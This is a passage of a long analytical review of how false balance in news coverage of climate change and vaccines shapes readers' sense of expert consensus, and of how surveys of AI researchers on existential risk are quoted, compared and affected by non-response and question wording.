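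Conflict also makes a better news story. Boykoff and Boykoff describe how the United States' isolation at international climate talks created drama that attracted reporters. Rachel Wetts, cited by McAllister and colleagues, found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as releases calling for it. A preference for conflict would explain the difference, but so would opponents being better known or having better press offices.

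Some of the supply of dissenting experts was organised. In 1998 somebody leaked to the press a draft plan from a group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations that had met at the American Petroleum Institute's Washington office. The group wanted to recruit scientists who already shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with $600,000 for media work. It planned to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. This would have required a content analysis, the method Boykoff and Boykoff later used to criticise the kind of coverage the group wanted.

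In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by funding research and promoting scientists who could keep the question looking open. They also describe how a handful of scientists moved on from tobacco to casting doubt on global warming. Petersen and colleagues, citing the book, note that early contrarians obtained equal press time by invoking the Fairness Doctrine, a rule for American broadcasters that the government dropped in 1987. An organised campaign can therefore get coverage without fooling reporters if it appeals to a rule they already respect.

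Spreading the vaccine story took much less money. According to CJR, science and health reporters handled most of the early coverage of Wakefield's paper and kept it in proportion. Activists then pitched the story to other writers as human interest and urged them to report both sides, according to *A dangerous balancing act*. Journalists who didn't specialise in science ended up writing more than 80 percent of British stories about the vaccine. Public figures also helped spread the story. Tony Blair, then prime minister, and his wife declined to say whether their son had had the vaccine. In the United States, a congressman who believed that vaccines had caused his grandson's autism held hearings in 2000, which led to Wakefield's first coverage in the *New York Times*.

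*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the American president's September 2025 warnings about the painkiller and autism, finds that reporters again presented the warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. The review doesn't count articles, so it can't show how common this was, but a president's statements are very easy for reporters to obtain.

### Coverage and belief

None of these counts measures what readers came to think. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) argues that Boykoff and Boykoff never established that newspapers had distorted public understanding, because surveys had repeatedly found that Americans strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. This is a good objection to the paper's larger claims, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because a person can accept that the climate is changing and still think that scientists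 are split over it. The second belief is *perceived consensus*, a reader's estimate of how far experts agree, and balanced coverage would be more likely to damage it than to damage acceptance of climate change itself.

The evidence on vaccines is mixed too. spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008) reviews a book by a researcher named Boyce, who analysed news reports and drew on audience surveys, focus groups and interviews. Boyce concluded that the media had a major impact and tended to favour the case against the vaccine. CJR reports that several studies linked British coverage to falling vaccination rates. In the United States, however, epidemiologists in Philadelphia found that MMR vaccination had started to decline years before news coverage increased sharply in 2001, so newspapers can't have started the decline. An experiment is needed to separate an article's effect from other influences on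 a reader.

### Trying the same method on AI

Somebody who wanted to repeat Boykoff and Boykoff's study on AI would lack a standard for judging bias. A coder can mark an article that gives Corbyn and the IPCC equal attention as biased because the IPCC has published reports backed by strong evidence. An article that sets Hinton's estimate of extinction risk beside LeCun's dismissal of it would also go in the third row of the table, but no comparable body of evidence shows which of them the reporter should have emphasised. The same is true of an article quoting two philosophers who disagree about whether a chatbot could be conscious.

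Coders could use a good survey of experts to check whether an article represents the spread of expert opinion fairly, without deciding who is right. They would have to compare each article with expert opinion at the time it was published. The climate consensus grew firmer over the years that Boykoff and Boykoff studied, and the IPCC finding of a "discernible" human effect that they cite came out in 1996, so they may have judged some reporters of the early 1990s too harshly. McAllister and colleagues could apply one rule to 15 years of articles because the answer stayed the same. For claims about what AI can do, coders using a rule written in January might mark accurate articles wrong by December.

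The dispute over labels would probably be worse in debates about AI. A list of AI "doomers" drawn up by their opponents, or of "deniers" drawn up by a campaign to halt AI development, would have the same weakness as the DeSmog profiles. Sorting people by their answers to a specific factual question would be safer. An expert can think AI could cause human extinction and still oppose a government pause on its development, or the reverse.

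The newsroom causes of selective citation don't depend on having a standard to measure coverage against, and there is little reason to think they are limited to climate and vaccines. Reporters covering AI also have deadlines and often can't judge a technical dispute for themselves, so they will tend to rely on the experts who are easiest to reach, whichever side those experts are on.

Editors who apply the lesson of the vaccine scare to AI could also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a valid warning. CJR describes a Finnish researcher who faced months of ridicule and accusations from colleagues because he or she suspected that the flu vaccine Pandemrix was causing narcolepsy in children. Other studies later confirmed the link. Some scientists said the Wakefield affair had made them slower to believe reports of side effects. The same caution may have spread to newsrooms, since only a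 few British or American reporters covered the story.

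## Experiments on what readers conclude

To test how an article affects readers, researchers randomly assign people different versions and ask them all the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance can explain, the versions must have caused the difference. For selective citation, the most important outcome is perceived consensus, or how much readers think experts agree.

### Two comments beside the correct figures

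Koehler ran four experiments to test whether readers are immune to false balance when they know exactly how many experts hold each view. The participants were Americans recruited online and paid 25 cents each.

In three of the experiments, the experts were film critics. Participants saw ten unnamed films from 2013, five that critics had mostly praised and five that had divided them. For each film, a table showed how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative, and participants estimated the film's overall score out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews. A control group saw only the table. Another group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labeled as such.

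In all three experiments, participants who read the excerpts distinguished good films from mediocre ones less sharply, though the excerpts should have made little difference because the table already covered every review. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in *Cohen's d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of answers within a group). Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The 0.59 came from the experiment in which participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, so they couldn't skip the reading. Even that effect looks modest in points out of 100. The group with the excerpts gave the good films an average of 84, against 89 in the control group, and both groups gave the mediocre films about 54.

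In the fourth experiment the experts were a panel of leading American economists. Each of the 393 participants saw one of four statements, along with the percentage of the panel that agreed with it.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86 | 10 | 4 |
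| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38 | 27 | 36 |

Some participants also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Koehler then asked everyone how much agreement there was, how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The probability that two panel members share an opinion can be calculated from the percentages. It is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87 percent, for the carbon tax and about 34 percent for automation.

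The two comments made people see less agreement among the economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where nearly all of them agreed. The comments hardly changed how much agreement people saw on the two statements that divided the panel. The effect was small, accounting for 2.8 percent of the variation in answers left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. The comments also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the carbon tax and taxi fares to guide government policy, an effect of 1.9 percent by the same measure.

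The effect was clearest for the vaguest question, about how much agreement there was. For the question about 20 further economists, Koehler couldn't rule out chance. That question was the closest to recalling a number from the table, so perhaps readers remembered the number well enough but felt that it meant less agreement.

### Why the figures didn't cancel the comments

Koehler proposes four explanations but doesn't test any of them directly. The one closest to selective citation is that people neglect how an example was chosen. In a 1980 experiment that Koehler cites, participants watched an interview with a prison guard. They knew that the researchers had picked him because he was unusually cruel, but they still formed a worse opinion of prison guards in general.

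Another possibility is that two opposing comments make readers divide expert opinion into two categories, and people who think in two categories tend to estimate closer to an even split. Or the conflict itself may make readers feel uncertain. People who hear both sides of a legal case can be less confident in their predictions than people who hear one side, even when the extra information makes them more accurate.

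Koehler's remaining suggestion is that two comments which cancel out are useless information, which dilutes the effect of useful information. Koehler thinks this is less likely, because two typical reviews didn't blur people's judgments in the same way. But this is weak evidence against dilution, because in the experiment Koehler relies on, the people who read typical reviews scored between the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

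Warning readers that quotations were selected may not protect them from misjudging expert agreement. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) gave 307 people a media report on whether body language reveals lying, which stated that nearly 90 percent of experts consider such cues unreliable. Adding three comments from each side still lowered perceived consensus and support for policies in line with what most experts think. Some participants were also warned about the "fake debate" strategy, but this had minimal effect.

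### Readers without the figures

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only the claims for a link, one gave only the claims against it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the article with claims on both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

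These readers had no count of the experts, but Koehler's participants made the same kind of mistake with one in front of them.

Dixon and Clarke also found that the belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the link between reading the balanced article and being less certain, a pattern researchers call *mediation*. This fits the idea that readers first misjudge the experts and then adjust their own view. But the experiment randomised only the articles, not what readers believed about experts, so the order could be partly the other way round. A reader whom the article made nervous about vaccines might have concluded that experts must be nervous too.

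Not every experiment has found such effects. Koehler describes one by Corbett and Durfee in which adding a disagreeing expert to a newspaper article did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers, though adding studies with opposite results did. In another, by Jensen and Hurley, two conflicting articles made readers see more uncertainty about one issue and less about another.

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment on 1,000 Americans. Even modest amounts of scientific dissent made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it, regardless of their income or education. Support was highest among people who received no information about the scientific debate.

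Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that the public assumes a very high degree of consensus by default. That would explain why even a report of strong agreement could disappoint readers, but surveys on climate change don't fit this conclusion very well. In the 27-country experiment described below, people guessed before reading anything that about 85 percent of climate scientists accept that humans are changing the climate, which is 12 points too low. A simpler explanation is that people who hear nothing about a debate don't think about scientists' disagreements until a figure below 100 percent reminds them. In either case, a reporter who accurately writes that most experts agree may leave readers more doubtful than if the article hadn't mentioned expert opinion.

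### Adding the weight of evidence

Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, tested weight-of-evidence reporting, which tells readers where most experts stand, in three experiments on climate change. Arguments from people who rejected the scientific consensus made readers perceive less consensus, even when paired with an argument from the other side. But people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the science. A Northwestern University news item about the research, *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), more cautiously describes the effects as weaker after a reminder of the consensus.

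The person rejecting the consensus had the same effect on readers whether or not they had relevant expertise. This suggests that readers may not discount the views of a famous scientist writing outside his or her own field.

These results can be consistent with Koehler's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp found that contrarian arguments did less damage with a statement than without one. Koehler found that people who had the figures and the comments saw less agreement than people who had only the figures, even though the figures gave better information about the experts than any sentence could. Both findings would hold if a statement undoes most of the damage but the quotations still have a small effect. The subject may matter too, since most people have already heard that scientists agree about climate change, whereas few will have known what economists think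 of taxi fares.

The wording and presentation of a statement about expert agreement also seem to affect how well it offsets false balance. Koehler cites work by Kortenkamp and Basten suggesting that a vague statement, such as a remark that one expert represents a minority view, doesn't fully remove the effect. Dixon and colleagues found that a numerical statement about vaccines did more to offset false balance in readers' own beliefs when it appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. Order probably matters less, since in Koehler's economics experiment, showing participants the table before rather than after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

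### The gateway belief model

The *gateway belief model* is a theory of how perceived expert consensus could affect what people believe and want. In this model, someone who learns that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate raises their estimate of the consensus. The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, and these beliefs in turn increase their support for public action.

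Sander van der Linden and three colleagues published the founding experiment on the "gateway belief model" in 2015. In this model, people's perception of scientific agreement influences their own beliefs about climate change, which in turn influence their support for action. The researchers asked 1,104 people about climate change, told most of them that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and asked again. A control group read about unrelated topics. They reported that the results supported the model.

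Dan Kahan's *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) reanalyses their data and reaches a different conclusion. People who saw the message raised their estimates of the consensus, ending 12.8 percentage points above the control group. But the two groups barely differed on anything else, as the following scores out of 100 show.

| Outcome | Message group's lead over the control group |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.3 points |
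| Share of climate change due to humans, assuming it is happening | 2.6 points |
| Worry about climate change | 2.5 points |
| Support for doing more about it | 2.5 points |

Chance could easily have produced any of these four gaps. Kahan argues that the original paper hid this because its table of before-and-after answers combined the message and control groups for every question except the one about consensus. Belief in climate change rose after people read the message, but it rose just as much among people who read about *Star Wars*.

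Kahan also objects to the statistical model behind the theory. It measured the message's effect only on perceived consensus and relied on correlations for every later step. For instance, people whose estimate of the consensus rose also tended to become more worried, but this could happen without either change causing the other. Someone who felt more agreeable the second time they answered might have moved every slider to the right.

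This objection is strong against the claim that the experiment confirmed the model, but it is weaker evidence that the message did nothing. Kahan's statistics imply that the true effect on support could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. All four gaps are also in the direction the model predicts. With only one control condition among eleven, the experiment was too imprecise to show whether the message had an effect.

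Larger studies have since found small effects on belief. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans that van der Linden co-wrote, reports support for the chain. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12, on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d.

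Most earlier research on climate messages came from the United States. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people, mainly through social media, with samples ranging from nine people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. One group read the usual message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another group read the same message plus a statement that 88 percent of surveyed climate experts call climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither.

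The table shows the effects of the usual message. The last column converts each effect into the chance that a random person who read the message would score higher than a random person in the control group, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, that chance would be 50 percent.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Chance that a message reader scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 63.0 percent |
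| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 52.8 percent |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 51.7 percent |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51.4 percent |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6 percent |

Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support for public action. They say that their experiment doesn't test the gateway chain, because they did not measure every belief before people read the messages. Still, the results are roughly what we would expect if each step in the chain had only a weak effect on the next. If each step passed on a fifth of the previous effect, 0.47 would shrink to about 0.09 for personal beliefs and then to about 0.02 for support. Nobody measured that fifth, which is a guess that fits the results. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.02,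 and this one had about 3,500. The gateway model may therefore be correct but have almost no practical importance, at least when people read one message once.

The extra sentence about a crisis did not increase people's belief in one, their worry or their support. People's guesses about the 88 percent figure were already fairly accurate. Citing research on small amounts of dissent, Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent may not be high enough to convince anyone further.

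Kahan describes two earlier American experiments in which consensus messages backfired, one among people who strongly favoured free markets and the other among politically sophisticated Republicans. Većkalov and colleagues found instead that people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they had started with lower estimates.

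### Outside the laboratory

Kahan objects more broadly that people in experiments have to look at the message. In a blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan says it is a mistake to treat a laboratory experiment as better evidence than ten years of expensive campaigns about the scientific consensus on climate change. On this view, if hearing about the 97 percent consensus changed minds, those campaigns should have changed them by now.

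The trouble with this argument is that nobody knows what Americans would believe about the climate if the campaigns had never happened. Opponents of climate action were also campaigning during the same years. But Kahan is right that laboratory results don't show how a message will do when it competes with everything else in a person's day. Kahan and Carpenter (2017), in *Out of the lab and into the field*, ask researchers to test their findings in the real world as rigorously as in the laboratory. Kahan objects to overstating what one experiment showed, not to telling the public about the consensus.

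In *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, Carnes and Henderson (2025) studied a nonprofit group that had mailed postcards based on published research about climate messages. They identify attention as a key barrier, which makes sense because people can throw away a postcard unread. A conversation is harder to ignore. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants talked to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, and the consensus messaging shifted beliefs about climate change.

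Effects also fade over time. According to a summary of *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, 40 percent of a consensus message's original effect remained after 26 days. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov that Kahan cites, people who read such a message thought it more likely that humans were causing climate change, but six months later their estimates no longer differed reliably from their starting estimates. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) surveyed the same Americans four times and found that sceptical opinion articles also weaken the effects.

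The gains are limited even while people are paying attention. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, report that messages about the scientific consensus did the most to convince people that the world has warmed.

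Reading one message is also a poor approximation of following the news for years. A person who follows a subject may see dissenters quoted dozens of times, and small effects could add up or fade between articles. Koehler's film experiments are weak evidence that they can add up. After ten films, people who had read two opposing excerpts about each one rated the critics' overall agreement about one standard deviation lower than the control group did, a much bigger effect than on any single film's score. But some of them may only have been describing the 20 excerpts they had read, which Koehler had picked because they were extreme.

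### Experiments on AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in experiments whether stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. They showed people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This counts against the common complaint that coverage of existential risk distracts from present harms, but it doesn't show whether the readers misjudged what experts think.

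*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where its two authors were the moderator and the speaker. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

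Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the existential risk from AI, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to stop them. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Both figures are correct, but the median could only move in jumps because the answers were ranges, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. A headline about a 20-point rise would therefore be accurate but very misleading.

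People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before also went up.)

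The bottom row is limited evidence that experts saw through the talk, because it covers only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their minds. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people the talk had impressed might have decided in retrospect that they had known very little.

The study had no control group, which is a bigger problem. The *Star Wars* readers in the gateway experiment also became more convinced of climate change, and a before-and-after study can't separate this drift from the effect of a talk. Social pressure could also have raised people's answers, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, since the audience had just heard an hour-long argument for high numbers. Because everybody heard the same speaker, the study can't show whether newcomers are especially receptive to warnings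 about AI or to any confident expert, including a sceptic who might have lowered their answers.

Neither study varied what people heard about how many experts agree. To test the effect of selective citation, researchers could give everyone the same article about AI, quoting an expert, and tell only some of them how the rest of the field had answered the same question. They would then ask everyone to estimate how expert opinion is divided, and could compare those estimates with a real survey of experts.

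Until someone runs that experiment, the climate and vaccine results apply to AI only where expert opinion is similarly distributed. If nearly all experts agree on an AI question, quoting one from each side will probably make readers think the field is more divided than it is, even if the article gives the figures. If the field is split, Koehler's minimum wage results suggest that quoting one expert from each side does little harm, though Koehler didn't test an article that quotes only one side. The results on consensus messages are harder to apply to AI, because those messages tell readers that 97 percent of scientists agree. If a survey found AI experts split 60 to 40, an accurate report of the split would tell readers that many experts dissent, and Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment suggests that this could make readers doubt there is a problem.

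## Surveys of experts on existential risk

In October 2023, the median AI researcher in one large survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. In the summer of 2024, only 3 percent of AI researchers in an even larger survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both results could easily be true of the same people, but a writer can quote the first to portray the field as alarmed or the second to portray it as calm.

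### What the two surveys asked

The 2023 survey is one of a series by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The team had invited every such person whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 in all. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid participants $50 each.

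Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines will exist one day, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

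| What people estimated | People | Median | Share who said at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5 percent | 38 percent |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
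| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be a likelier cause than AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate is 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances overall. Most of this gap arises because people prefer round numbers, so the median stays at 5 until half the group answers 10 or more, then jumps to 10. The share answering 10 or more is 47 percent for AI advances overall and 51 percent for loss of control. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it doubles the number a journalist would put in a headline.

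The paper describes the last three shares in one place as people who said at least 10 percent and in another as those who said more than 10 percent. The second description can't be right for the question about control, because if 51 percent had answered above 10 percent, the median would have been above 10 percent. The error matters because many people probably answered exactly 10 percent.

The larger survey, from University College London, appears in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted papers in AI-related categories of an online repository since 2020. This population is broader than AI Impacts', and includes scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. The team sorted the 3,718 free-text answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into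 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

A researcher could think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity and be certain that AI will flood the next election with fake videos. That researcher could consistently answer "10 percent" in the AI Impacts survey and "fake videos" in the London team's survey. Many people worry more about a likely harm next year than about an unlikely catastrophe decades away, and whether they should is a separate question from how likely they think each one is.

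When Grace and colleagues asked AI Impacts' respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked only seventh by extreme concern. The answers to the two surveys were therefore roughly similar where the questions were roughly comparable.

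The London categories also separate some of the risks that AI Impacts' respondents estimated together. A researcher's fear that terrorists would use AI to design a plague would probably have fallen under malicious use in London. In the AI Impacts survey, such a plague would count as extinction caused by AI advances if it killed everyone.

### Three percent of what?

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the London team, answers "Our survey suggests not". But the team had asked what worried people most, and people can be concerned about more than one thing. By the same reasoning, the survey would suggest that AI researchers aren't concerned about bias (4.5 percent), privacy (4.0 percent) or the environment (1.3 percent) either.

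The 3.4 percent also depends on where the coders drew the lines. Four other categories cover closely related worries.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0 percent |
| Existential risk | 3.4 percent |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 percent |
| Safety | 1.6 percent |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 percent |
| Sum | 12.0 percent |

(Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue.)

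These five categories cover at most 12 percent, because coders could put one answer in up to three of them. "Rogue AI escapes our control and kills everyone" might count three times in the sum. The categories cover at least 4.0 percent, which would be the total if all the answers in the other four were also in the alignment category.

The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range. The percentages in O'Donovan and colleagues' table add up to about 137, so the average answer had only about 1.4 codes. The team also combined four categories (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use). These sum to 26.8 percent, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of them, so few answers fell into more than one. With similar overlap, the five categories above would cover about 11 percent of answers, though this is a guess. Some of those answers had nothing to do with extinction,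 such as one in the advanced AI category that reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI."

Even if the figure is 12 percent, most researchers named something else, which supports the London team's broader point that public debate about AI covers a narrower range of worries than researchers have. It doesn't support the claim that the other 88 or 97 percent think extinction is unlikely, because nobody asked them that.

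Either side can also quote the AI Impacts survey misleadingly. Among 671 respondents, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. A sceptic could write an accurate and reassuring article from these two figures without mentioning that nearly half of that 68 percent also saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

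### Who answered, and who didn't

*Non-response bias* is error caused by differences in opinion between people who answer a survey and those who don't. Most researchers did not respond to either survey, so this bias could distort either one. The usual first check is the response rate, but people quote several different rates for the London survey.

| Stage of the London survey | People | Share of those invited |
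|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100 percent |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6 percent |
| Finished | 5,318 | 5.3 percent |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3 percent |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent for their London survey. AI Impacts, defending its own survey, puts the London survey's rate at 4 percent and its own at 15 percent. Each number is accurate, but the 15 percent counts everyone who entered any response, so the fair comparison is with London's 7.6 percent. If we count only people who reached the end, the rates are 14 percent for AI Impacts and 5.3 percent for London. AI Impacts' response rate was therefore about two or three times London's, rather than almost four times.

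AI Impacts also complains that the London team apparently threw out 20 percent of completed surveys. The team says it kept only people who clicked "yes" on the consent form. That is a good reason to drop the rest, though it still shrinks the sample.

A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't show how much there is. If researchers who were too busy to reply hold the same views as those with more time, even a 5 percent response rate doesn't bias the results. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggests that their views differ. Mitchell received AI Impacts' invitation and didn't respond, because she rarely answers strangers' requests for more work. She thought that people who get less email or are keen to make their voices heard would be more likely to reply, and that this would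 favour junior researchers.

Bias from respondents' seniority can't have mattered much, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. A bigger worry is that people keen to make their views heard may be more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. Some of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received the invitation.

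Grace's main reply is that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said that they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which any safety researcher presumably has. Suppose we remove all of them, and suppose that every one had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. In the full sample, 58 percent gave such an answer. Without them it would be

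(58 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 53 percent,

so the median would still be at least 5. The share who said at least 10 percent is less secure, and could fall from 38 percent to 31.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. People who had barely thought about AI risk seem unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to exaggerate it.

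This is a strong reply to the charge that worried researchers produced the 5 percent. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that most people who answer these surveys probably aren't doing a careful risk analysis. The unchanged median suggests that he is right, because a group that had hardly considered the question gave the same number as the rest. The survey may describe researchers' opinions well and still be weak evidence of the risk itself. Grace doesn't dispute this, and says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

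Bias can also come from researchers who skip the survey because they dislike the topic. Dietterich read the questions and declined. According to AI Impacts, about 15 percent of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see only the first three pages, and extinction doesn't come up until the third, so many of them probably leave for other reasons. But if all of them would have put the risk below 5 percent, including them would lower the share of respondents who put it at 5 percent or more from 58 percent to 49 percent, and the median would fall to just under 5 percent.

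The same could happen if the people who never opened the survey were only slightly less worried than the people who did. About 85 percent of those invited gave no answer. The median for everybody invited would fall below 5 if fewer than about 49 percent of the silent group would have said 5 or more, compared with 58 percent of those who answered:

0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48.6 = 50.

A gap of less than ten points would therefore be enough, and no vague invitation or $50 payment can rule that out. (The gap could also run the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than others, and those who did respond gave higher medians.)

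Still, a median of 3 percent instead of 5 would hardly change what the survey shows. Fifty-eight percent of 2,704 people, or about 1,570 published AI researchers, saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace says she did the survey because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about such outcomes. The survey refutes that assumption even if every researcher who ignored the email thinks the risk is zero.

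The London survey has the same problem with non-response and fewer safeguards against it. The team didn't pay people to respond, and its paper reports no comparison of people who responded with people who didn't. The team does acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field.

Mitchell's other objection is that AI Impacts left out conferences devoted to AI ethics. Even a 100% response rate would not address this, because the survey would still miss people who weren't on its list. Researchers who study discrimination by today's systems might give lower estimates of extinction risk, or might refuse to give a number.

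### How much the wording matters

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. AI Impacts found a large one in its questions about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. It asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance by certain years. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

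Estimates of very small risks may depend even more on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes a result from a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues on a forecasting tournament. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percent.

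If that effect is general, "5 percent" might just be how people write "very unlikely" when a survey asks for a percentage. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that many respondents wrote 10, 20 or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny chance. These points are reasonable, but they don't show which format better captures what people believe. As far as Grace knows, the effect has been found only once, and someone should test for it among AI researchers.

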